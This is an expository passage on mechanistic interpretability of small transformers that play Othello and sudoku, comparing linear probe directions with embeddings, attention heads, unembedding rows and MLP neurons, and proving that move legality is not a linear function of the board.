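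The raw embedding could contribute directly only at the position where the move was just played. *How OthelloGPT computes that cells are blank* examines this case with Nanda's probes. In one test game, a player takes B3 on the 30th move. At every other position, the output of the first attention layer separates an empty B3 from an occupied one. On the 30th move, most of the signal comes from one neuron in the first MLP, which fires when B3 has just been played and writes strongly against the "B3 is blank" direction. The neuron's input comes almost entirely from the embedding of B3, with little from the attention layer.

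The note finds one such neuron for every square outside the centre. The embedding therefore identifies the latest move clearly, but largely along directions that these neurons read. The neurons then convert this information into the direction the probe reads. It is unclear why the model needs this extra step, since the embedding could have pointed along the probe direction directly. The note suggests that the model may have capacity to spare.

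For earlier moves, the note follows the signal through individual heads. Counting from zero, head 2 carries the record of the previous move and head 3 that of the move before it. Heads 0 and 7 attend to every second move starting one move back, and head 6 to every second move starting two moves back. Nanda and colleagues report the same division of heads, numbered differently. The note traces only the last two moves in full and infers the rest from the attention patterns. It also finds that, for all eight heads, passing the embedding through V and O and projecting the result onto a square's "blank" direction gives a spike exactly where that square is played. This makes the literal reading of the maximum a little more plausible, though a clear spike doesn't require a cosine near −1.

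In a model trained on two versions of Othello, the probe directions depended strongly on which token stood for which square. Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, trained one transformer on ordinary Othello and on a copy that differed only in which square each token stood for. They then trained separate probes for the two games. The cosine between corresponding probe directions, such as the two for "C3 is mine", averaged about 0.03, no more than for random probes. After one rotation per layer, fitted to align the two sets, it averaged 0.98. The model had stored the same board structure in two orientations, one for each assignment of tokens to squares.

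Fitting a rotation can make even unrelated directions look similar. Chawla and colleagues found that random probes reach a cosine of 0.68 after such a fit, so a figure like 0.86 would be less impressive if it had come from one. Nanda and colleagues took the map between the embedding and the probe from the model's own V and O matrices instead of fitting it, which makes their figure of −0.862 much stronger evidence than its size alone suggests.

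### The same feature without a probe

Sparse autoencoders offer another check on whether a probe creates the feature it finds. They learn a large dictionary of vectors without labels and describe each activation as a sum of a few of those vectors. Zhang (2026), in *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning*, applied them to a transformer with 6 layers and 128 dimensions that plays Othello on a six-by-six board. To interpret each dictionary entry, Zhang fitted small decision trees that use about 700 yes-or-no facts about the game to predict when the entry is active.

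One autoencoder entry in the first layer was active until square 8 was played and inactive afterwards. In the example game, it was on for the first three steps. Its F1 score, which combines misses and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect match, was 1.000. A similar entry in the third layer tracked square 16 and stayed on for 26 steps. Such entries closely match the probe's "empty" feature, although the autoencoder was given no labels for empty squares. Early layers have more features with such simple descriptions. In the first layer, 35.8% of the entries analysed had an F1 score above 0.99, compared with 6.8% in the last.

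These entries are also more closely tied to the model's predictions than a probe is, because of how the autoencoder was trained. Autoencoders usually learn to reproduce activations, but Zhang trained this one to preserve the transformer's next-move predictions while using as few entries as possible, which discouraged entries that contributed nothing to those predictions. The transformer kept nearly all of its accuracy when the autoencoder's output replaced the original activations. This is some evidence that later layers use the record of unplayed squares, though the training does not guarantee that every remaining entry affects the predictions.

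### Embeddings drawn as boards

A cosine averaged over 60 squares hides which squares a token's embedding is related to. A cell-by-cell similarity map keeps this detail by comparing the embedding with the probe direction for every square and showing the results on a board. Such maps have been drawn for a small Othello model from March 2025, which plays on a six-by-six board with 32 playable squares. The model has 8 layers, 8 heads per layer, 256 dimensions and about 6 million parameters. After training on 2 million random games, its top prediction was an illegal move 0.03% of the time.

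This model's embedding and unembedding matrices are untied. Its developer kept them separate because a move that has just been played is never legal on the next turn, so with tied weights the layers would have to cancel the high score that the move's own embedding would give it. After training, the embeddings and unembeddings were nearly perpendicular, so the model did use different directions for the two.

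The first map concerns the latest move. The developer had trained one set of probes for whether each square is empty now and another for whether it was empty one move earlier. The two differ only for the square just played, so subtracting the first set of directions from the second gives directions for the latest move. When the developer plotted the token embeddings in these coordinates, each one highlighted its own square. This is expected, because the token is the move, but it confirms that the probe coordinates are sensible and that the information the "empty" circuit needs is present from the start.

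A map of the embeddings in "yours minus mine" coordinates shows that the embedding of a move is related to the squares whose discs the move might capture. The labels fit because after the move it is the opponent's turn, and from the opponent's side the captured discs are "yours". The embedding is a fixed vector, so it can't depend on the discs on the board in a particular game. It can supply only a first guess, which the layers then have to correct.

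This pattern could also arise just because nearby squares often have the same colour. The corner square A1 and its diagonal neighbour B2 help separate the two explanations. They are often the same colour, and their "yours minus mine" probe directions are aligned. But a move on B2 can never capture a disc on A1, since there is no square beyond the corner, and the embedding of B2 lacks the corresponding alignment with A1's probe direction. The map therefore follows possible captures more closely than shared colour.

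The map still doesn't show whether the model uses this first guess. An ownership probe could align with the embedding of B2 only because playing B2 makes certain captures likely, even if no component of the model uses the embedding as a guess about ownership.

### Head L2H5 and the fading of positional embeddings

The developer of the six-by-six model next looked for heads that write along the "empty" directions by measuring, over 200 games, how much of each head's output lay in the space spanned by the 32 "empty" probe directions. L2H5 (layer 2, head 5, both counted from zero) had the highest share. The direction for D5 alone accounted for more than half of the variance in its output. The head attended to the D5 token if that move had already been played, and otherwise to the first position in the sequence.

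To explain this behaviour from the weights, the developer first compared the head's matrices with the probes one at a time. The results were hard to read. The key matrix W_K was strongly aligned with the latest-move direction for D5, but with a negative sign in many of the head's 32 dimensions. Such signs have no meaning by themselves. For a query position i and a key position j, the attention score before softmax is

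x_iᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K x_j

Multiplying the same row of W_Q and W_K by −1 leaves every attention score unchanged. More generally, for any invertible matrix M, replacing W_Q with M W_Q and W_K with (M⁻¹)ᵀ W_K leaves their product W_Qᵀ W_K unchanged. The value and output matrices can also be changed without changing their product.

The solution is to treat the product W_Qᵀ W_K as a single matrix and multiply it by a probe direction on each side. If q is a direction for some property of the query position and k is one for some property of the key position, then qᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K k gives this pair's contribution to the attention score. The developer did the same with the product of the value and output matrices, using a latest-move direction as input and an "empty" direction to read the output.

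This requires a direction for "first position in the sequence". The positional embedding of that position, which seemed the obvious choice, worked poorly. When the developer projected the stream onto the positional embeddings, the projections identified the position at the input, but by layer 2 the embedding of the first position no longer had any discernible meaning. The original vector is still a term in the sum that makes up the stream, but the layers add other vectors that can cancel or outweigh it.

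The model still encoded position, but no longer along the directions of the input embeddings. A newly trained probe for four properties (first, odd, even and last position) was 100% accurate from the middle of layer 0 to layer 6. Comparing an embedding with activations or weights deep in the network can therefore miss information that is still there, and a newly trained probe is the better choice.

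The new position direction made the head's mechanism clear. Queries from any position except the first give a high score to a key where D5 has just been played. If there is no such key, the first position gets the most attention. In the OV circuit, a D5 move produces "D5 is not empty", while the first position and many other moves produce "D5 is empty". The head therefore attends to the move D5 if it has been played, and otherwise outputs "D5 is empty". This reading involved a judgement call, because the developer had to multiply the first-position direction by 10 to get the expected pattern and guessed that the model's bias terms made this necessary.

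It is unclear why the model needs L2H5. Probes can identify empty squares almost perfectly after the first attention layer, so the head recomputes information that the residual stream contains two layers earlier. The developer suggested removing the head and measuring the effect on the board representation and the predictions, but did not run this test. L2H5 has one of the most legible mechanisms in any Othello model, readable from the weights on both the input and output sides, but it may make no difference to the moves the model predicts.

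### AlphaToe and directions taken from weights

AlphaToe, a one-layer transformer from July 2025 that plays tic-tac-toe, allows a related comparison without a probe, between its positional embeddings and the direction to which a head's query matrix responds most strongly. The embeddings of positions 6 and 8 have projections above 0.5 on this direction, and those of positions 5 and 7 have projections below −0.5. Because the players alternate, the two pairs belong to different players, so the direction seems to separate their turns, at least late in the game. The fading of positional embeddings does not affect this comparison, because no earlier layer adds to the stream before the head reads them.

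This tests a direction in the weights rather than a probe direction. The direction has the advantage of belonging to a component that reads the stream, whereas a probe is something a researcher adds. But it has no label, so a researcher has to infer its meaning from the inputs that project strongly onto it, and four positions could fit more than one description. Reversing the direction would describe the matrix equally well, so its overall sign is arbitrary and only the contrast between the two groups is meaningful.

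*Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (Franco, Loughridge and Crovella, 2026) provides theoretical support for reading features from an attention head's main directions, known as its singular vectors. The paper uses a toy model with 20 features in 10 dimensions, whose only attention head had to attend whenever one particular feature was present in the query token and another in the key token. After training, the head's attention matrix had a single large singular value, and the two corresponding singular vectors pointed along those two features. The alignment also appeared with 20 pairs of features in 50 dimensions. In those runs, the features the head needed had become nearly perpendicular to one another, which is necessary for each to match its own singular vector.

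Franco and colleagues prove that the match is exact for a single pair when the features spread evenly over all dimensions, and approximate when the overlap between features is small enough. The true features of GPT-2 and Pythia are unknown, so they could check only a consequence of alignment in these models, that a few singular vectors account for most of a head's attention score. They found this in both models.

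These results apply only partly to AlphaToe, because Franco and colleagues decompose the product W_Qᵀ W_K, while the AlphaToe comparison uses the query matrix alone. As with L2H5, a matrix M can change W_Q and its main input direction without changing any attention score. The projections show that the query matrix distinguishes between the two groups of positions, but this distinction may not affect attention, because the key matrix could give that direction little or no weight.

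### Beyond the first layer

In deeper layers, heads no longer receive plain token embeddings, so repeating the "empty" calculation there requires a different input to the OV circuit. *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, a bachelor's thesis project, used probe directions to test whether heads copy the colour of each disc from earlier positions. Because "mine" and "yours" swap every turn, a head has to swap the two labels as it copies if it looks back an odd number of moves, and keep them if the number is even. The project passed directions such as "tile is mine" through each head's value and output matrices and used cosine similarity to compare the results with the "yours minus mine" direction. The cosines mostly followed the expected pattern for colour, but there were some surprises in the test of whether the heads also wrote that a disc had just flipped.

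This is weaker evidence than the first-layer result because a probe direction is only a read direction, whereas a token embedding is a write direction. The author therefore also took activations from 64,000 games, kept only the part of the stream along the average activation and the probe directions for "mine", "yours" and "flipped", and passed this part through the attention layers. On occupied squares, the result gave the same colour as the real attention output 81.8% of the time, rising to 97% for some combinations of layer, square and stage of the game. Copying therefore explains much, but not all, of what these heads do.

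The project also tested which inputs the final MLP needs. This MLP normally receives the stream after seven layers plus the output of the last attention layer. The author replaced the seven-layer stream with the stream after only one layer. On 1,024 games, the model's top prediction was then illegal 0.061% of the time, against 0.007% for the intact model. The stream after one layer already contains an almost perfect record of the empty squares, so the final MLP may be using that record. But the last attention layer still had access to everything the model had computed in between, and it could have supplied the same information.

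## Comparing probes with the unembedding, cell by cell

The unembedding matrix is the last part of the network to read the residual stream, and each of its rows belongs to one possible move. If a move's row points along the probe directions of the board facts that make the move legal, the weights show which facts go with that prediction. A researcher can check this as follows:

1. Take the unembedding row of one move, multiply in the gains of the final layer normalisation, and subtract the average row.
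2. For every cell, form two contrasts from the probe's weights: "empty" minus the average of "mine" and "yours", and "yours" minus "mine".
3. Compute the cosine between the row and each contrast.
4. Write each cosine into its cell. This gives two board-shaped maps, one for emptiness and one for ownership.
5. Repeat for every move.

Software often does the first step. Cao and colleagues loaded Othello-GPT with TransformerLens, a library that by default folds the normalisation gains into the neighbouring weights and centres the unembedding. The researcher still has to choose which layer's probe to use. A probe from a late layer is closer to the unembedding but more likely to have picked up the model's predictions.

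The four centre squares of a six-by-six board are never empty, so each of the 32 moves has 32 emptiness cosines and 36 ownership cosines, for a total of 2,176. With 256 dimensions, chance alone gives these cosines a standard deviation of about 0.06, and we should expect about one to fall beyond ±0.22.

### What different explanations predict

If the unembedding were unrelated to the board directions, both maps would contain only noise. If a row reflected only whether the move's square is empty, the emptiness map would have one bright cell, on that square, and the ownership map would have none.

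If a move's unembedding row reflected the whole flanking rule, its ownership map would superimpose every line along which the move can enclose discs, because the row is a single vector. On each line, "yours" would appear next to the move's square and "mine" further out. Three lines start from the corner A1: along row A, along column 1 and along the diagonal. B3 is on none of them, so its value should be near zero. The flanking rule is the same in every corner, so the maps for the four corners should be close to mirror images.

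Correlation would produce almost the same maps. A late probe for "A1 is empty" can gain accuracy by detecting the model's prediction of A1, and so can one for "B2 is yours", since B2 is "yours" more often than usual when A1 is legal. Both explanations also suggest a stronger match with "A1 empty" than with "B2 yours", because A1 must be empty to be legal, but B2 need not be yours if another of A1's three lines is complete. Cells such as B3 are more informative because they play no part in whether A1 is legal, so any alignment there would point to correlation.

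### The maps for the six-by-six model

In these maps for the six-by-six Othello model's unembedding, the row for A1 aligned strongly with "A1 empty", "B2 yours" and "C3 mine". This configuration makes A1 a legal move, because a disc there would enclose B2 between A1 and C3. In general, a move's row aligned with its own square being empty, an opposing disc next to it and one of the player's own discs behind that disc.

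The developer thought the model uses a correlation in place of the rule. The three facts often hold when A1 is legal, but A1 can also be legal through column 1 while B2 is empty. The model's use of the diagonal fits this interpretation, since the diagonal may stand out because it is the most common way for A1 to become legal. On a six-by-six board, C3 is one of the four starting squares and always has a disc, whereas A1's other two lines run along the edge and need discs there.

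Because of this overlap, raising the logit for one move also changes the probe readouts for other squares. If the model adds αu to the residual stream, where u is the unembedding row for A1, the readout of a probe direction w changes by α(w · u). Raising the logit for A1 therefore pushes the readout for B2 towards "yours" and the one for C3 towards "mine", whatever is on those squares. The developer found a neuron that uses the discs on F3 and F4 to detect when F2 is a legal move. When it raises the logit for F2, it also shifts the readouts for E3 and D4, which lie on a line the neuron doesn't use.

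This might explain why the board probes in this model become less accurate in late layers. Their accuracy peaks at over 98% around layers 5 and 6, then falls as the model writes its predictions. But overlap can't be the whole explanation, because the developer trained a new probe for each layer, and a new probe can correct for overlap as long as the directions are linearly independent. For example, the exact probe measured feature a without error even though b's write direction overlapped with a's. There was room for independent directions, since the developer counted only 163 known ones (embeddings, unembeddings, positions and board facts) in 256 dimensions.

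Results from the eight-by-eight model cast further doubt on the explanation. Cao and colleagues measured probe accuracies of 99.40%, 99.48% and 99.43% after its last three layers, so writing the predictions barely affects its board representation. The same count gives about 300 directions in 512 dimensions, so this model doesn't have much more room than the smaller one. The developer also raised another possibility, that the smaller model stops maintaining the board once it has worked out the legal moves.

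### Late probes may detect predicted moves

The alignment could also come from the probe detecting the model's predictions. Nanda notes that it is hard to distinguish such a correlation from an overlap the model uses, or from one that arises because the model has too many features to keep them all perpendicular.

Some neurons in layer 4 of the eight-by-eight model probably each promote the move to a single square. Their outgoing weights align with the unembedding row for that square, with cosines of about 0.8 to 0.9. The weights also align, less closely, with the square's "blank" direction, which makes the neurons look as if they detect that the square is empty. Detecting this in layer 4 would be odd, because the first attention layer has already supplied that information. The "blank" direction came from a probe trained after layer 6, and it probably resembles the unembedding row closely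 enough to explain the alignment.

Even so, the late probe can't be detecting only predicted moves. Nanda applied the layer-6 probe to the activations after layer 4 without retraining it, and it still recovered the board state very well. The predictions are less complete after layer 4, so a probe that depended mainly on them should have done much worse. The probe direction is more likely to be mostly a board direction with some of the unembedding mixed in.

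One could separate emptiness from legality by training the probe for "A1 is empty" only on positions where A1 is illegal. A1 is empty in some of these positions and occupied in others, but it is illegal in all of them, so legality can't help the probe. If the probe still aligned with A1's row, a correlation between emptiness and legality could not explain it. Comparing maps from successive layers would also help, because alignment that the probe picks up from predictions should grow as the predictions form.

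### Why direct alignment cannot be the whole mechanism

Suppose the alignment is real, and the model computes the logit for A1 by adding up the board facts in the map. That sum could not give the right answer on every board, because legality in Othello is not a linear function of the board.

A1 is a legal move if B2 is "yours" and C3 is "mine", or if B1 is "yours" and C1 is "mine". The four boards below differ only in these cells. A1 and A2 are empty on all of them, so the line along row A can't make A1 legal.

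| Board | B2 | C3 | B1 | C1 | Move on A1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yours | mine | empty | empty | legal |
| 2 | empty | empty | yours | mine | legal |
| 3 | yours | empty | yours | empty | illegal |
| 4 | empty | mine | empty | mine | illegal |

A linear score is a constant plus one weight for the state of each cell:

s(board) = b + Σ_c w(c, state of c)

B2 is "yours" once and empty once on the two legal boards, and the same is true on the two illegal boards. The other three cells also match in this way. The total of all the weights is therefore the same for both pairs:

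s(1) + s(2) = s(3) + s(4)

If some threshold θ separated legal from illegal boards, s(1) and s(2) would both be above θ, so their sum would be above 2θ, and s(3) and s(4) would both be at or below θ, so their sum would be at most 2θ. The two sums are equal, so there is no such threshold. If we score the boards by the pattern in the maps, with one point each for "B2 yours", "C3 mine", "B1 yours" and "C1 mine", every board in the table scores 2.

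C3 is never empty on a six-by-six board, but a version with discs on all four cells (B1, C1, B2 and C3) works there. Let D4 be "yours" and let D1 and E5 be empty, so neither line can be completed further out. A1 is legal if B2 and C1 are "yours" while C3 and B1 are "mine", or if all four discs are the other way round. It is illegal if all four are "yours" or all four are "mine". Each cell is again "yours" once and "mine" once in both the legal pair and the illegal pair.

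The four boards may not all occur in real games with the same discs elsewhere, but the other discs only have to match on average. This is because a linear score also fails if a set of legal positions and a set of illegal positions have the same average features. Othello-GPT also has to deal with unfamiliar boards. Li and colleagues found that its predictions followed the rules even after they edited the represented board into one that no legal game can reach.

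A linear score still fails after softmax, even though softmax makes each move's probability depend on all the logits. Take another move that is legal on all four boards. The difference between its logit and A1's would have to be small on the first two boards and large on the last two, but the difference between two linear scores is also linear, so it can't fit that pattern either. Yet the model does separate legal moves from illegal ones. In the games that Nanda examined, legal moves had log probabilities of around −2 and illegal ones around −11, which makes a legal move about 8,000 times as likely.

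The model must therefore compute something nonlinear between the board representation and the logits. The final layer normalisation can't provide this nonlinearity, because it only rescales all the logits at a position together. MLP neurons can, by responding to combinations of board facts. This also explains how a linear probe can detect legality without contradicting the proof. Cao and colleagues trained one on activations after layer 5, at the position where a move had just been played, and it classified moves as legal or illegal with 89% accuracy. By then, the model's MLPs have already combined the board facts nonlinearly, so the probe is not limited to adding up cells.

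The proof shows only that a linear score must fail on some boards. Such a score could still be right most of the time, and the model might use it as a first estimate that the neurons then correct.

### The logit lens

Researchers can look for such early estimates with the logit lens, a technique from 2020. It applies the final normalisation and the unembedding to the residual stream after an earlier layer ℓ, as if the remaining layers did not exist:

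logits_ℓ = W_U norm(x_ℓ)

The maps compare an unembedding row with a probe direction, whereas the lens measures how far an activation already points along that row. The lens can miss a prediction that the model stores along other directions and converts later, so a layer may hold a prediction even when the lens gives a poor result.

Nanda and colleagues applied the lens to every layer of Othello-GPT. After the first layer, the top move was illegal 21.5% of the time. This error rate fell with each later layer, to 15.2%, 11.2%, 7.9%, 4.9%, 1.5%, 0.4% and finally 0.1%. When they applied the same unembedding to an untrained network, the error rate was 85.6%.

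The first layer's picks are legal 78.5% of the time, which is more than knowledge of the empty squares alone would allow. The untrained network's picks are legal 14.4% of the time, which suggests that eight or nine of the 60 moves are legal on average. About half of the squares are empty at a typical point in a game, so a random empty square would be legal roughly a third of the time. The first layer must therefore already use some information about which empty squares are likely to be legal, well before the layer where the board probes are most accurate.

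Nanda and colleagues also used the lens to find that, from about move 30, the correct moves often appear before the full board does. Getting all 64 squares right is a strict test, because even a probe with 99.4% accuracy per square would get the whole board right only 68% of the time if its errors were independent. When they counted only the squares needed to make each legal move playable, the correct moves still often appeared first.

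The method is otherwise biased towards detecting the board before the moves. Each layer had its own trained board probe, while the lens used the final unembedding at every layer and may have detected the moves later than the model computed them. The moves therefore probably do come before the board in many late positions.

An empty square becomes more likely to be a legal move as the game goes on. The simpler rules that Nanda and colleagues suspect in late positions may therefore combine emptiness with facts such as whether the player's own discs surround the square or it is on the border. If so, the alignment between A1's row and "A1 empty" could account for much of the model's prediction for A1 near the end of the game and much less of it in the middle. A map can't show this difference because it has only one value per cell for the whole game.

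The board probes also become less accurate towards the end of the game, and in a growing share of positions they don't get the whole board right at any layer. Nanda and colleagues leave open whether the model may not need a perfect board because the simpler rules work, or may have learned those rules because it has trouble computing the board.

### The unembedding of a sudoku model

Sudoku is a different test because its rules apply to groups of cells. The solver must fill a nine-by-nine grid so that every row, column and three-by-three box contains each digit from 1 to 9 once. In *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026) trained a transformer with 8 layers and 576 dimensions on step-by-step solutions to 2.7 million puzzles. Its vocabulary has 729 placement tokens, one for each digit in each cell, such as "5 in row 1, column 1".

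Each sequence contains the puzzle's clues, a marker that ends them, and then the placements made by an ordinary solving program. The program first fills cells with only one possible digit (naked singles), then places digits that have only one possible cell in some row, column or box. If neither rule applies, it guesses, and special tokens mark the start of a guess and the return from a failed one. The trained model solved 97.5% of 150,000 new puzzles.

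The logit lens works well on this model just before its last MLP. Kniazev and Fijalkow compared the logits of the nine digits for the cell in each of more than a million naked singles, and the correct digit ranked first 98.77% of the time. This shows that the model has already computed the cell's digit, but not that it has selected that cell for its next move.

The unembedding rows themselves have a clear structure. The table gives the average cosine between the rows of two different placements.

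| What the two placements share | Average cosine |
|---|---|
| Same cell, different digits | 0.216 |
| Same digit and row, different boxes | 0.200 |
| Same digit and column, different boxes | 0.196 |
| Same digit and box, different rows and columns | 0.071 |
| Same digit, row and box | 0.365 |
| Same digit, column and box | 0.379 |
| Same digit only | −0.021 |
| Same row only | −0.018 |
| Nothing | 0.000 |

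Chance can't explain these values. Cosines between placements that share nothing have a standard deviation of only 0.007, compared with 0.042 for random directions in 576 dimensions. The average row can't explain them either, because the rows have almost no common component. All the cosines together, including each row's cosine of 1 with itself, average about 0.003, so mean-centring would change little.

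Placements of the same digit in one row have vectors with a shared component, so the model can lower all their logits at once by writing along a single direction. This is useful because a 5 anywhere in row 1 rules out every other 5 in that row. Different digits in the same cell also have similar vectors, which lets the model raise their logits together. When a cell becomes a naked single, neurons in the last MLP raise the logits of all nine digits for that cell by about 3. The correct digit's logit was already the highest of the nine, so it remains the highest.

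This structure is weaker evidence than a match with a probe, because it involves only the unembedding matrix. If we rotated all 729 rows together, every cosine in the table would stay the same, but the rows' cosines with the probe directions could change completely. The table therefore doesn't show whether, or how, the unembedding is related to the model's representation of the grid. The rows could also be similar because training tends to give similar vectors to tokens that become likely or unlikely in the same contexts.

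A stronger test would compare the probe direction for "there is a 5 in row 1" with the unembedding rows for placing a 5 in row 1. If the model uses the fact directly to rule out those placements, the cosines should be negative. Kniazev and Fijalkow found that probes for such facts about whole rows, columns and boxes are perfectly accurate in the middle layers, whereas probes for the digit in each cell reach only about 80%.

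Direct alignment could also do more in sudoku than in Othello. The rules allow a placement if the cell is empty and the digit is missing from its row, column and box. Subtracting one point for each failed condition gives allowed placements a score of 0 and all others −1 or less, so a linear score separates them perfectly. Recognising a naked single is harder, because each of the other eight digits must appear in the cell's row, column or box. Suppose only 2 and 3 remain to be excluded. The cell is a naked single if its row contains both digits, or if its column contains both. It is not one if the row and column both contain 2 but neither contains 3, or the reverse. The features of the two naked-single cases again have the same sum as those of the other two cases, so no linear score can separate them.

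The last layer of the sudoku model may also be a better example of predictions disturbing the board representation than the six-by-six Othello model. Probes for whether a digit is still possible in a cell are perfect in layers 4 to 6 but much worse in the last layer, while probes for digits in rows, columns and boxes don't show this drop. If the direction for "5 is possible here" overlaps with the unembedding row for placing a 5 there, the neurons that raise the logits of all nine digits would make all nine look possible when only one is. A new probe would have trouble correcting this, because 729 directions cannot all be linearly independent in 576 dimensions.

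## Neurons that connect board directions to predicted moves

An MLP neuron can combine board facts nonlinearly, and its weights show which facts it responds to and which moves it affects. If its incoming weights align with the probe directions for "A1 empty", "B2 yours" and "C3 mine", and its outgoing weights align with the unembedding row for A1, the neuron probably detects one way that A1 can be a legal move.

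### How a neuron computes "empty and yours and mine"

If x is the residual stream after normalisation, a neuron adds this vector to the stream:

GELU(w_in · x + b) w_out

Here w_in and w_out are the incoming and outgoing weights and b is a bias. GELU multiplies its input z by the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, which shrinks most negative inputs to nearly zero.

Suppose the neuron can read three values from the stream. The first, e, is 1 if A1 is empty and 0 if not. The other two, o_B2 and o_C3, are 1 if the disc on that square is yours, −1 if it is mine and 0 if the square is empty. With suitable weights, the input to GELU is

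z = 4e + 4o_B2 − 4o_C3 − 10

If A1 is empty, B2 is yours and C3 is mine, z is 2 and the neuron's activation is 1.95. If any of the three conditions fails, z is at most −2 and the activation is close to zero (−0.05 at z = −2).

Two such neurons are enough to classify the four boards that no linear score could classify correctly. One detects the diagonal through B2 and C3, and the other the column through B1 and C1. On each of the two legal boards, one neuron fires and the activations add up to 1.95. On the two illegal boards, each line has only one of its two discs, so neither neuron fires and the total is −0.09. If both neurons write along the unembedding row for A1, the A1 logit separates the legal boards from the illegal ones.

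When A1 is legal along both lines, both neurons fire and the logit rises twice as much. But in random play, being legal in two ways doesn't make a move more likely, so some other part of the model has to compensate.

The output comparison is more direct than the input one. The dot product of the outgoing weights with the unembedding row gives the neuron's direct effect on the logit per unit of activation, apart from the final normalisation. On the input side, the incoming weights and the probe are both read directions, so their cosine does not measure how the neuron responds to the fact. In the two-feature example, a neuron that reads only b would have a cosine of −0.6 with the exact probe for a, although changing a would not affect it. An interpretation based on weights therefore needs to be checked against the neuron's activations on real boards.

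### Neuron 1393

The best-known example is neuron 1393 in layer 5 of Othello-GPT, counting layers from zero. It involves the squares C0, D1 and E2, which lie next to each other on a diagonal. Nanda also counts columns from zero, so these squares would be C1, D2 and E3 in ordinary notation.

Nanda found neuron 1393 before training any probe. Nanda took the first 30 moves of a game, after which C0 was a legal move, and changed the last move from H0 to G0, which made C0 illegal. Nanda then ran the model on the altered game while resetting individual neurons to their values from the original game. Resetting neuron 1393 alone recovered 75% of the difference in the logit for C0.

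This was much more than the neuron's direct effect through the unembedding, so later layers must have contributed. In both games, one neuron in the final MLP strongly lowered the logit for C0. It lowered the logit much less when Nanda restored neuron 1393 in the altered game.

In the reverse test, Nanda put activations from the altered game into the original one, and changing any single neuron did little damage to the prediction. Neuron 1393 was therefore nearly sufficient to restore the prediction in this game, but not necessary for it. The model may have learned backups because it was trained with dropout, which randomly sets parts of the activations to zero.

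The incoming weights suggested a clear rule, matching "C0 blank", "D1 yours" and "E2 mine", which together make C0 a legal move. The space spanned by the probe directions accounted for 64% of the neuron's input. By comparison, a random vector would have about 24% of its squared length in the space of the 124 board directions that Nanda counts. The match is strong, especially since Nanda had not chosen the neuron for its similarity to the probe, but a substantial part of the input remains unexplained.

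The activations supported only part of the rule. In the top 1% of about 3,000 positions, ranked by the neuron's activation, D1 was always yours and E2 was always mine. In a larger comparison, nearly all high activations occurred when the whole diagonal pattern was present. But the neuron also had negative activations in many positions with the pattern, so the pattern alone is not enough to make it fire strongly. The neuron may need a further condition that the weight comparison missed.

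The outgoing weights strongly raised the logit for C0, but they also raised the logit for D1 a little. This was also slightly puzzling, because D1 has a disc on it whenever the neuron fires strongly. The increase probably does little harm, because the logits for illegal moves are so far below those for legal ones that D1 would remain an unlikely prediction.

### Neuron L5N415 in the six-by-six model

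L5N415, neuron 415 in layer 5 of the six-by-six model, uses F3 and F4 to detect when F2 is legal. Board maps of its incoming weights in three sets of coordinates (emptiness, "yours minus mine" and the token embeddings) showed that it responds to F2 being empty, F3 being yours and F4 being mine. Maps of its outgoing weights, with unembedding rows in place of embeddings, showed that it raises the logit for F2.

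This chain is better evidence of use than a direct match between the unembedding row for F2 and the probe direction for "F3 yours". A direct match could arise because the probe has picked up the model's predictions, whereas L5N415 takes input from the residual stream and changes the logit. If its incoming weights do respond to F3's state, the model uses that state whenever the neuron is near its threshold.

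However, the interpretation of L5N415 is based only on its weights. The weights also suggested a complete rule for neuron 1393, but its activations showed that the rule was incomplete. Testing this interpretation would require recording how often L5N415 fires when its three conditions hold and measuring how removing the neuron affects F2.

### A bag of heuristics

These two neurons could be atypical. In 2024, a broader investigation of Othello-GPT concluded that the model probably relies on many separate rules, each for a small part of the board, which is known as the "bag of heuristics" account. The investigation did not rule out that the model also has a more general algorithm.

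Some of the rules update the board representation instead of predicting a move. Neuron L1N421 fires when a player has just played A4 and there are discs on B4 and C4. It pushes the representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours". A neuron in the previous layer inhibits it if nobody has played on B4. The rule is only approximate, because L1N421 also fires when B4 or C4 is "mine", and later layers have to correct the mistake. The rule applies only to these squares.

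The researchers then looked for neurons that detect legal moves. They defined a pattern as one move, one direction and one number of enclosed discs, and searched for neurons whose firing matched a set of patterns for the same move. They found 610 neurons with an F1 score above 0.99 on 60,000 board positions. Those in layers 4 to 6 covered 75.2% of the 1,036 patterns that fit on the board. Excluding the 76 patterns for moves on the four centre squares, where nobody can play, they covered about 81% of the 960 patterns that can make a move legal.

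"Heuristics" is a good name for rules like L1N421's, but it suits these detectors less well because each one's pattern is an exact condition for a legal move. A complete set of detectors would implement the flanking rule case by case. The detectors are tied to particular squares, but this is only weak evidence against a general rule. A neuron's incoming weights are fixed, so a transformer, unlike a program that can loop over the board, may need separate neurons for different squares whichever method it learns.

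Removing individual detectors in layers 3 to 6 lowered the probability of their move by only 1.5% on average, while removing those in the final MLP raised it by 15%. The final-MLP neurons detect that a move is legal and then lower its logit, so a neuron's incoming weights don't show whether it promotes a move or suppresses it. The investigators suggested that this suppression helps the model give all legal moves the same probability by compensating for moves that several earlier neurons promote at once.

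If the model depends on many separate rules, there may be gaps between them. Cao and colleagues found that the probability of an illegal move rises during the game, reaching 7.1% at move 58. This is consistent with such gaps but doesn't show that they cause the errors.

### Describing neurons with decision trees

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* made the search systematic by fitting a decision tree to each neuron. Each tree predicts the neuron's activation by asking up to four yes-or-no questions in a row. The questions could be about the state of any square, the latest move or the discs that move had flipped. The researchers trained the trees on 6,000 games.

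The trees explained more than 70% of the variance in activation (R² above 0.7) for 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5 (45%). Linear regression on the same facts consistently did worse, as we should expect if the neurons respond to combinations of facts.

The researchers turned each tree into a rule by dividing its end points into "on" and "off". Each path to an "on" end point is a list of conditions joined by AND, and the neuron's description joins these lists with OR. A search for "C0 blank and D1 yours and E2 mine" returns all neurons whose descriptions match it.

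The trees don't use the neurons' weights, so they are a fairly independent check on the comparison with probes. For each neuron, the researchers listed the probe directions with unusually high or low cosines to its incoming weights. The facts that mattered most in the trees overlapped with these lists more than the facts picked out by simpler methods. The two approaches therefore support each other. However, the researchers treat the probe-based list as the correct answer, which is too generous given what cosines between read directions can miss.

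A tree describes when a neuron fires but not what it writes, so interpreting the neuron also requires looking at its outgoing weights. The researchers examined the four neurons that best matched "G2 was just flipped". Two wrote "G2 is yours", as expected, and the other two did something else related to G2.

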